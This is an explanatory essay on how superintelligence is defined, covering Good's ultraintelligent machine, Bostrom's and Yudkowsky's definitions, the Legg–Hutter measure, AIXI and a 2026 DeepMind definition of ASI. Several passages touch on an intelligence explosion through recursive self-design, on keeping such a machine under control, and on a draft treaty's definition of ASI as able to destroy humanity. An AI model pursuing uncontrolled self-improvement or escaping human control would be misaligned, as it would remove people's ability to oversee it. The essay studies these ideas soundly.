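# Defining superintelligence: speed, general problem-solving, good judgement and inventive thought

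## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level. Merriam-Webster dates the word's first known use to about 1822, and Dictionary.com still lists a sense that fits unusually clever people, but most writers today use it to mean machines. The statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every human in all intellectual activities, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the present term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

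Hardly anyone disputes the short definition in the first sentence, but people disagree about what has to be far above the human level and which humans set that level.

### Intelligence has no agreed definition

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what intelligence is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), contains 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or good sense. Lewis Terman, who revised Binet's test for American children, preferred the ability to think abstractly, but abstract thinking then has to be defined too. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems,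 and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

Legg and Hutter found more agreement among the definitions they collected than the number of definitions suggests. Most treat intelligence as a property of an individual that interacts with an environment. They tie it to success at a goal and include the ability to cope when goals and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combine these features in their own definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They do not call it the correct definition. They think it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct, though some are clearly more precise or more general than others.

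The summary leaves several disputes unsettled, and one that matters a good deal for superintelligence is whether using fewer resources makes a system more intelligent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. By this definition, a machine that reaches the same answers as a person with less time or energy is more intelligent than the person. Legg and Hutter (2007) reject this view in a companion paper, *Universal Intelligence*. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would rank it above the human for having a smaller brain. They do give credit for learning quickly from little data, so they object to counting computing resources, not to counting every kind of efficiency.

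More recently, Ng (2025) has questioned the framework itself in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, pointing out that a program generating pictures has no obvious environment or goal. Ng proposes instead that intelligence is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it, which makes intelligence local to each concept. Ng gives the example of pigeons, which can classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training but are otherwise ordinary pigeons. Under this definition, superhuman intelligence is common and not very exciting, because any machine that beats people at one task has some.

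### AGI and ASI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the median person as the human standard.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that is superintelligent across virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one field.

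*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) complains that authors often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly complained to Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say AGI now mean ASI. This confuses how good a system is with how widely its abilities reach, although the two vary separately. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate.

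### Five blanks

A definition of superintelligence has to specify five things: which abilities count, how many domains they must cover, which humans the system must beat (the comparison class), by what margin, and with what time and resources. If it omits any of these, readers have to supply their own answers.

A chess program is a useful first case because nobody disputes the facts. The ability is choosing good moves, and the only domain is chess. The comparison class is the best individual, say Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. The margin is so wide that Carlsen could not expect to win a match. Both sides play to the same clock, with no limit on the program's hardware. By these criteria, the program is superintelligent at chess. It even counts as "a superintelligence" under Merriam-Webster's definition, which includes an entity that surpasses humans only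 "in some particular measure of intelligence".

Changing one entry at a time can change the result, even though the program itself stays the same. If the definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, the program fails. If Carlsen can use a laptop running the same program, the margin disappears. If the program can examine only as many positions as a person can, the contest gets much closer, because, as Legg and Hutter observe, brute-force search largely suffices for chess.

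Chess also shows that "better than the best human" may be a modest standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen is good at chess for a human, but that humans are bad at it. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. A system's lead over people therefore depends partly on how poorly people do the task, and a definition based only on that lead doesn't measure how hard the achievement was.

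Genewein and colleagues fill all five blanks for ASI, which is rarer than one might expect.

| Blank | A chess program | ASI in Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Choosing good moves | Performance on tasks of human interest |
| Domains | One | Virtually all |
| Comparison class | The best individual | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, all on one problem |
| Margin | Wins almost every game | Reliably outperforms the group |
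| Time and resources | Same clock, any hardware | Experts get 10 years and the technology of 2010; the ASI takes a tenth of the time or less |

The definition fixes people's tools at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so "human performance" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and asking it. The 2010 cutoff rules this out. Genewein and colleagues also consider another test, in which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They drop this test, partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one.

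Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends heavily on whom it is compared with. A system might match a good specialist in every field without exceeding the best specialist in any. No living person is at once an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and structural engineer, so breadth alone would put this system ahead of every individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but place it between AGI and ASI as they define it. If the comparison were with the median person, the system would have qualified long before it reached this level.

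The margin is where most definitions turn vague: "far", "significantly", "vastly". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which sorts AI systems into levels, offers a number instead. Its top level pits the AI against teams of experts on several families of tasks, under identical conditions that include the same price caps, and (among other requirements) demands a minimum score in each family:

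margin = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ standard error of the difference

A suggested threshold is a margin of 2, roughly the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. This is precise, but it measures confidence that a gap exists, not the size of the gap. Suppose the AI scores one point higher on average, and the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks the standard error is one point, the margin is 1, and the AI fails. On 400 tasks the standard error drops to half a point, the margin is 2, and the AI passes with the same one-point lead. A tester could therefore make the AI qualify as "far above" by lengthening the test, which is presumably not what the phrase means.

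### Reporting a meaning and stipulating one

Definitions also differ in purpose, which affects which objections count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which have to fit the way people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning that need not match past usage. A counterexample damages a descriptive definition, but it may show only that a stipulative one departs from existing usage.

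*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, stipulates that ASI means any AI with cognitive abilities so far beyond those of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This excludes a system that out-reasoned every living scientist but lacked that capability. The definition would therefore be a bad report of what people mean by the word, but it is much easier to defend as a trigger for legal obligations, because its purpose is to identify what the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments can stipulate even more freely. A US executive order of September 2026 told agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

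Most researchers' definitions fall between the two. Philosophers call a definition an *explication* if it respects the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The encyclopedia borrows a phrase to describe the aim, which is to find a "good thing to mean" by the word in a given context. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI is an explication, so it can reasonably refer to 2010 and tens of thousands of experts even though the word's ordinary meaning includes neither. It would be fair to object that the definition loses something central to the word, or that it does not suit their purpose of studying how AI might develop past the human level.

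### Defining a quality and measuring it

A definition can state what a quality is without giving a procedure for measuring how much of it something has. Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into an equation that scores an agent by its success over all computable tasks, but they acknowledge that nobody can run it directly as a test. The equation gives more weight to simpler tasks, judged by the length of the shortest program that describes each one, and no general method exists for computing that length.

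Tests that people can run tend to be much narrower. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades their difficulty by a formal measure of complexity. As of 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. They object that C-Test takers only watch for patterns and never have to act.

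A measure of intelligence can also work well for people and fail for machines. IQ tests predict academic performance in people, who can also do many things the tests don't cover. Legg and Hutter note that a machine made up only of routines for number series and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else. Under Boring's definition, which equates intelligence with the test score, this machine would be intelligent.

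Goldfeder and colleagues write that a definition nobody can measure is "not really much of a definition at all". This seems too strong as a claim about meaning. People understood what the distance from the Earth to a star was long before Friedrich Bessel first measured one reliably in 1838. Their practical argument, that fields move faster when researchers can measure progress, is better. And if a law or a forecast depends on a threshold nobody can measure, people will argue about whether a system has crossed it. Ng adds a reason to expect that argument in the case of superintelligence. Even with a clear definition, a judge cannot verify how good a system's work is if the judge's own margin of error is larger than the flaws left in the work.

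### Four qualities

Four qualities recur as candidates for what must be far above the human level. General problem-solving is success across a wide range of tasks. Speed is how little time a mind needs to complete a task. Good judgement means reaching sound conclusions or decisions when the evidence is incomplete and no procedure settles the answer. Inventive thought means producing ideas that are new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person. All four appear in the 2007 collection, which includes Binet on judgement and Minsky on hard problems. It also includes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum on finding an adequate solution "rapidly" in an immense space of possibilities, and the Renaissance physician Juan Huarte, who listed imagination alongside learning and judgement.

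A system can improve in speed, general problem-solving, good judgement or inventive thought without improving in the others. A faster mind, for instance, also reaches its bad conclusions sooner. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, told Musser in September 2026 that OpenAI's new model Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself and lacked a creative spark. He may have been wrong about Astra, but the distinction he drew between speed and creativity is easy to understand.

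## Surpassing human beings across fields

The most widely quoted definitions of superintelligence require a mind to be far ahead of human beings in all, or nearly all, intellectual activities, without singling out speed, judgement or invention. Writers have reworded this comparison many times since 1965. Some seemingly small changes affect whether a machine that is brilliant but has poor judgement would qualify, and one affects whether anything could qualify.

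### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore outperform the best person in each activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry.

No machine could meet Good's definition if it is taken literally. Tic-tac-toe is a simple intellectual activity, and a careful child can play it perfectly, so no machine can far surpass humans at it. Good presumably wasn't thinking of tic-tac-toe, but the word "all" includes it, and later writers have had to work around the problem.

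Good's definition also covers only machines, so it excludes whales. He joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent because, by one estimate, a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

It is also unclear whether the clever man in Good's definition may use a computer. Good thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. He noted that a chess player could already use a computer as "rough paper". Allowing the man a computer affects the comparison a great deal now, though it hardly did in 1965.

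### From the definition to the intelligence explosion

Good argued from the definition that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

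Good's argument depends on the word "all" in his definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at designing machines, so Good needs no separate evidence about that skill. If the definition allowed exceptions, machine design could be one of them, and the first step of the argument would not follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that because people designed the first machine, and that machine is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself. The later steps also assume what he calls the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

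Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would continue indefinitely but compound to only about 21%, leaving human intelligence slightly behind.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom's argument uses two different meanings of intelligence. He treats intelligence as a wide mix of human abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, but as a single quantity when he argues that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. A mix of abilities has no single number that can feed back into its own growth, and a high score on a single scale, such as IQ, doesn't guarantee any skill at building AI.

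This is a fair objection to an argument that uses one word for both things. It is weaker against a version Chalmers had already offered, which doesn't rely on general intelligence. That version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programs could write still better programs, and it requires the other abilities people care about to rise along with it. Whether each of them would is an open question, and he suggests that wisdom might track intelligence less closely than calculation does. Such an explosion could therefore produce a machine that far surpassed people in many fields but was still not ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

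Good also thought the distance from human level to ultraintelligence was short. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. In surveys reported in Bostrom's 2014 book, AI experts together gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty.

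### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", where Good had used the word "machine". It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The phrase "practically every" allows for exceptions such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

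He then lists some of the fields he means: "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". The phrase "practically every" allows exceptions, but the fields named in the definition can hardly be among them. A machine that proved theorems and designed drugs better than anyone alive would still fail the 1998 definition if it consistently gave foolish advice about what to do with the results, because it would lack general wisdom.

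In his 2014 book, Bostrom dropped the list and defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of "humans in virtually all domains of interest", as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes him. Wisdom and creativity are presumably domains of interest, so the two definitions agree on most systems. But a foolish machine could arguably qualify under the 2014 definition, because wisdom is only one domain and the definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, not every one.

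The wording also changed from "the best human brains" to "humans", which could mean typical people, the best specialists or everyone working together. A system would surpass typical people long before it surpassed everyone working together. "Of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts, so a domain that matters to tax lawyers might not qualify for someone else.

The wording tends to loosen further as people repeat it. AISafety.info stresses that "virtually all domains" is an important part of the definition, but then explains that "superintelligence" usually means a system far above human intelligence in "most domains". A system that far surpassed humans in six fields out of ten would fit the second description but not the first.

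### How far above

The words "much", "far" and "greatly" don't specify how far superintelligence must exceed human intelligence. Chalmers defines AI+ as any artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The comparison with a mouse sounds more exact than "far", but it works only if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If distance means subtraction, the human is 99 points ahead of the mouse and superintelligence begins at 199, about twice the human score. If distance means a ratio, the human scores 100 times as high as the mouse and superintelligence begins at 10,000. Facts about mice and people don't determine which to use. Chalmers acknowledges a version of this problem. If his argument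 for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, he accepts that it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions well enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, avoids a single scale by grading a machine separately in each domain. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, gives five grades:

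- Optimal: nothing could do better.
- Strongly superhuman: better than every human by a significant margin.
- Weakly superhuman: better than every human most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Subhuman: worse than most humans.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. Without the word "optimal", the definition would be impossible to meet, because even a superintelligence can't beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe. Playing perfectly is enough to satisfy the definition. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent in a real match it badly wanted to win. Tic-tac-toe on paper is a tiny domain with a known limit on performance, but a real match between two players allows far more possible moves.

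He also points out a consequence that doesn't depend on a scale. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person or group should be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would have known that too and corrected for it. Someone who can repeatedly and correctly predict the direction of a system's errors in some field has therefore shown that the system isn't superintelligent by this definition. If nobody can, that proves much less, because people may know too little about the field.

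*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by percentile. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can reach the top level for narrow systems without being a superintelligence.

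Percentiles are easy to understand and require only a ranking of performances, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart those performances are. A system that barely beats the best person and a system that no person could ever come close to beating both outperform 100% of humans. The top level therefore doesn't require a system to be "far above the human level", though most definitions do.

### Two hundred thousand person-years

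Genewein and colleagues compare their ASI with the top level of this scale, but theirs has to outperform large groups of experts instead of individuals. They set it against tens of thousands of experts, equivalent to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts get ten years and the technology of 2010, and the ASI gets a tenth of that time or less.

For example, 20,000 experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, or 5,000 careers of forty years each. The ASI has at most one year to produce something better.

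That total can mislead, because some work can be divided among many people and some can't. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI recently helped convert Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is remarkably fast compared with a small team, but 20,000 perfectly coordinated programmers would have only 25 lines each to convert and might finish in an afternoon. The ASI would have to be ten times faster than that. Choosing a move in speed chess, by contrast, can't be divided up, and 19,999 advisers would only hinder the player.

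Genewein and colleagues address the chess case in a footnote, which defines the human score on a task as the best that people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size. The score is therefore never lower than the best individual's. On tasks that can't be divided among people, the standard falls back to roughly the one Good set, the cleverest person alive.

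How much higher it is elsewhere depends on how much groups gain from adding members, and the evidence on this is poor. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, counted significant advances in science and technology from four published lists. Advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so on these figures adding scientists barely raised the rate of advances.

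Other participants replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the one before. That would also reduce advances per scientist, even if scientists were as able as ever. These informal counts and recollections are weak evidence. Still, if groups gain little from size on the hardest problems, 20,000 experts may be only somewhat better than 200, and the figure of 200,000 person-years makes the standard look higher than it is.

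An ASI has no comparable limit on size. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. The comparison may therefore be between a field of human researchers and a much larger field of machines.

### Human performance as a moving target

The 2010 cutoff stops better tools from raising the human standard. Chalmers faced the same difficulty with brain implants and other technology that extends the mind. In a 2010 paper, he fixed the human baseline at "current human standards" and counted people with such technology as artificial.

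The two solutions differ on how to treat a mathematician whose thinking depends heavily on an AI assistant. Under Chalmers's stipulation, she may be part of an artificial system, which counts as AI+ if it is intelligent enough. Genewein and colleagues keep her on the human side of the comparison, but without her assistant.

A fixed date also has a drawback. As time passes, beating the experts of 2010 becomes weaker evidence of how a machine compares with living people. In 2040, a system might easily beat the experts of 2010 and yet add little to what people could already do with the ordinary tools of 2040.

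The "human obsolescence" test, which Genewein and colleagues rejected, would avoid this. A system passes once human help no longer improves its results. A system that scores 90 out of 100 alone and 94 with human help would fail, because people are still contributing something.

The test also works well for tasks where performance has an upper limit. A perfect tic-tac-toe program passes on that task because nobody can improve it, although it could never "outperform" a competent human.

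The problem with the "human obsolescence" test is that people can use the system itself to amplify their own abilities. Even when a machine far outperforms every unaided human group, a person who knows how to direct it may still improve its results, so this test sets the higher bar. Genewein and colleagues also worry that readers would misunderstand the test. Even if people could add nothing to a powerful ASI's cognitive work, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. This second worry is a good reason to rename the test but a weaker reason to drop it.

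### Companies and the scientific community

Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though a large company can do things that no individual can. He gave two reasons. The first is that they are not intellects. This is hard to assess because he doesn't explain why networked computers can form an intellect when networked people cannot. The second is that they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

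The second reason is better, and other examples support it. *Superintelligence 5* describes someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than any other person could. Target as an organisation did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there.

Groups do best when work can be divided among their members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one source of their advantage. For example, a large accounting firm can get through more accounts than one accountant can. A corporation can also design every part of a smartphone at the same time. But AISafety.info points out that no number of programmers can write an operating system in one minute.

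In 2014 Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed, quality and collective. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster, while a quality superintelligence thinks better in ways that speed alone would not provide. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition of the third form as a system of many smaller intellects that together do vastly better than any "current cognitive system" in many very general domains.

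This still excludes every existing company, but now because existing groups are among the "current cognitive systems" that a collective superintelligence has to far outperform. Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present-day humanity could be regarded as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

A machine qualifies as a superintelligence under the general definition by greatly exceeding humans, which most readers take to mean individuals, while a group must vastly exceed all existing groups. If a machine and a government department had exactly the same abilities, both well beyond any one person's in virtually every domain, the machine could count as a superintelligence but the department could not. If the word is supposed to mark a level of ability at which something important happens, it is hard to see why that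 level should depend on what the system is made of.

Genewein and colleagues remove the oddity by requiring the machine to beat groups as well. The kinds of group that Bostrom excluded in 1998 can serve as the standard here, because a group can be very hard to beat on most problems without being a superintelligence itself. The objection about conversation disappears too, since the group can choose its best talker for that task. Groups are the better comparison for anyone who wants "superintelligence" to mean something the world has not seen before. People already live with organisations that can outthink any individual, so a machine that only matched those organisations would be less novel than a comparison with individuals suggests.

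### Narrow systems and the meaning of "virtually all"

A chess engine meets none of these definitions because it far surpasses people in only one field. A system can also look superhuman within a field only because someone has defined the field narrowly around what the system can do. Good pointed out that a chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions. A program that owed its lead to memorised openings would then lose that lead, although the principles of chess would be the same.

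When Bostrom wrote his 2014 book, essentially all AI systems in use were narrow. Current models can handle a far wider range of tasks, but their performance is uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect that by the time a system reaches the human median on most tasks, it will already be superhuman on many. If so, such a system would fall short of ASI mostly because of its weaker fields, and whether it qualified under a definition that requires breadth would depend on how many weak fields the definition allows.

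The table shows how a system fares if it far surpasses everyone in every field except social skills, or in every field except chess, and compares it with a large company.

| Definition | All fields except social skills | All fields except chess | A large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No, the definition names social skills | Probably | No, not an intellect |
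| Bostrom, 2014 | Arguably | Probably | No, existing groups are the standard |
| Yudkowsky | No | No, unless its chess is optimal | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Arguably | Probably | No, such groups are the standard |

Machine design is the exception that matters most for Good's argument. A system far above people at everything else could count as superintelligent under the 2014 definition and still be unable to start an intelligence explosion on its own. One that surpassed people only at designing AI might start an explosion, even though it would fail every definition in the table. Chalmers notes that the process need not begin at human level overall, so long as a system can improve itself or design better successors. People concerned mainly about an explosion therefore have more reason to watch for skill at AI design than to wait for a system that meets a definition of superintelligence.

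"Virtually all" also depends on how people count fields. Suppose a list contains 20 broad fields, and a system is far above everyone in all of them except law. It passes in 19 of the 20, or 95%, which might well be virtually all. If the list instead divided law into 30 specialisms and left the other fields whole, the same system would pass in 19 of 49, or 39%.

The phrase therefore has no definite meaning without a list of domains and a weight for each. None of the definitions in the table includes such a list. Genewein and colleagues use an equation, the Legg–Hutter measure, but only as a guide. They argue that intelligence forms a continuum on this measure, so they need no exact line between AGI and ASI as long as the two are far apart.

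## Intelligence as general problem-solving

A definition that compares machines with people has to specify which people, with what tools and in what year. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence in a way that applies equally to a person, a dog or a computer. A superintelligence would then be anything high enough on a scale that doesn't depend on humans.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

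The best-known attempt to define intelligence as general problem-solving is Legg and Hutter's equation, which Genewein and colleagues use as a rough guide to the gap between AGI and ASI. Legg and Hutter start with an agent that acts in an environment. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number showing how good its situation is. The agent doesn't know the rules in advance and has to work out what earns rewards.

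In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar each time it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the agent should always guess one. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up 81% of the time, and an intelligent agent should notice this after a few rounds and switch to guessing two.

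The measure combines an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which chooses each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rule for giving rewards. The coin game is one environment and chess is another.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
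- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

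Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. On an IQ test, 58 would be a wrong answer, and agents that expect simple patterns likewise tend to score higher on the Legg–Hutter measure.

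The measure strongly rewards breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A program that records which actions have succeeded, and usually repeats the most successful one, would score higher by exploiting simple patterns in many environments.

An agent's score also depends almost entirely on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity above 100 bits contribute almost nothing to the score, even though almost all environments are that complex. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits, so this still leaves many environments, and some with short descriptions, such as the board game Go, are very hard to do well in. But a superintelligence might differ from people mainly in how it handles intricate situations, such as a national economy,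 which would add almost nothing to its score.

### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers all possible futures, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase that reward.

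No computer can run AIXI or apply the measure directly as a test, because both depend on K, which no program can compute. Even if a program could compute K, AIXI's planning would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a way to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the end of a continuum that real machines can approach but never reach. No agent earns a higher weighted average reward across environments, though a program written for one task can do better than AIXI at that task. AIXI starts with no data, so they argue that a fair comparison with a trained language model would have to give AIXI the same training data first.

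AIXI gets the top score partly because the measure weights environments by the same probabilities that AIXI assigns them at the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent gets the maximum score if and only if it acts optimally given those weights, and calls this result unsurprising.

AIXI also marks the top of the scale, but Legg and Hutter don't know what a human would score. They suggest a human might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. The measure defines intelligence without reference to humans, but nobody can use it to call a machine superintelligent until there is a human score for comparison.

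### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the formal theory, a *reference machine* serves as the language. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn the following rewards in them.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
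|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.0008, or 0.238. Agent B scores 0.15 + 0.0563 + 0.0070, or 0.213. A has the higher total, although B does much better in two of the three environments.

A different reference machine could swap the complexities of the first two environments. B would then win by 0.270 to 0.107, although neither agent's behaviour would have changed.

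The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, but it can greatly change the weights in the Legg–Hutter measure. A program that translates one machine's language into another's has a fixed length, so changing machines adds at most that length to any K. An extra 100 bits makes little difference when a file's complexity is a billion bits. In the Legg–Hutter measure, however, K is an exponent, so the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

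Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen machine can seriously mislead AIXI. They construct one that makes AIXI give a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally only as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy, such as always choosing the left-hand door. If the agent departs from the policy, it earns no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

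They call AIXI's starting beliefs in this case a *dogmatic prior*. With one choice of numbers, AIXI is about 99% sure that leaving the policy leads to hell. It therefore values leaving at no more than 0.0099 and staying at more than 0.01, so it stays. Experience never corrects the belief, because an agent that always chooses the left-hand door sees the same things whether or not the right-hand door leads to hell.

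An AIXI with these beliefs can score close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the measure. Leike and Hutter also show that someone could rig the measure itself by choosing which machine defines it. An ordinary AIXI scores close to 0 on one machine, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on another. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent, some computable environments reward its particular behaviour and punish any agent that behaves differently. So if we dropped the weights and required a more intelligent agent to meet that standard, we could never call one agent more intelligent than another.

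Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what makes a machine natural. One could require short translations to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by calculating how likely each machine is to simulate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution.

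*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as one desirable property. For example, every environment could be required to have the same weight as a twin with its high and low rewards reversed. An environment that punished AIXI for its first move would then be balanced by one that rewarded the same move, so this crude way of rigging the score would fail. The requirement would exclude some bad machines but presumably leave many others.

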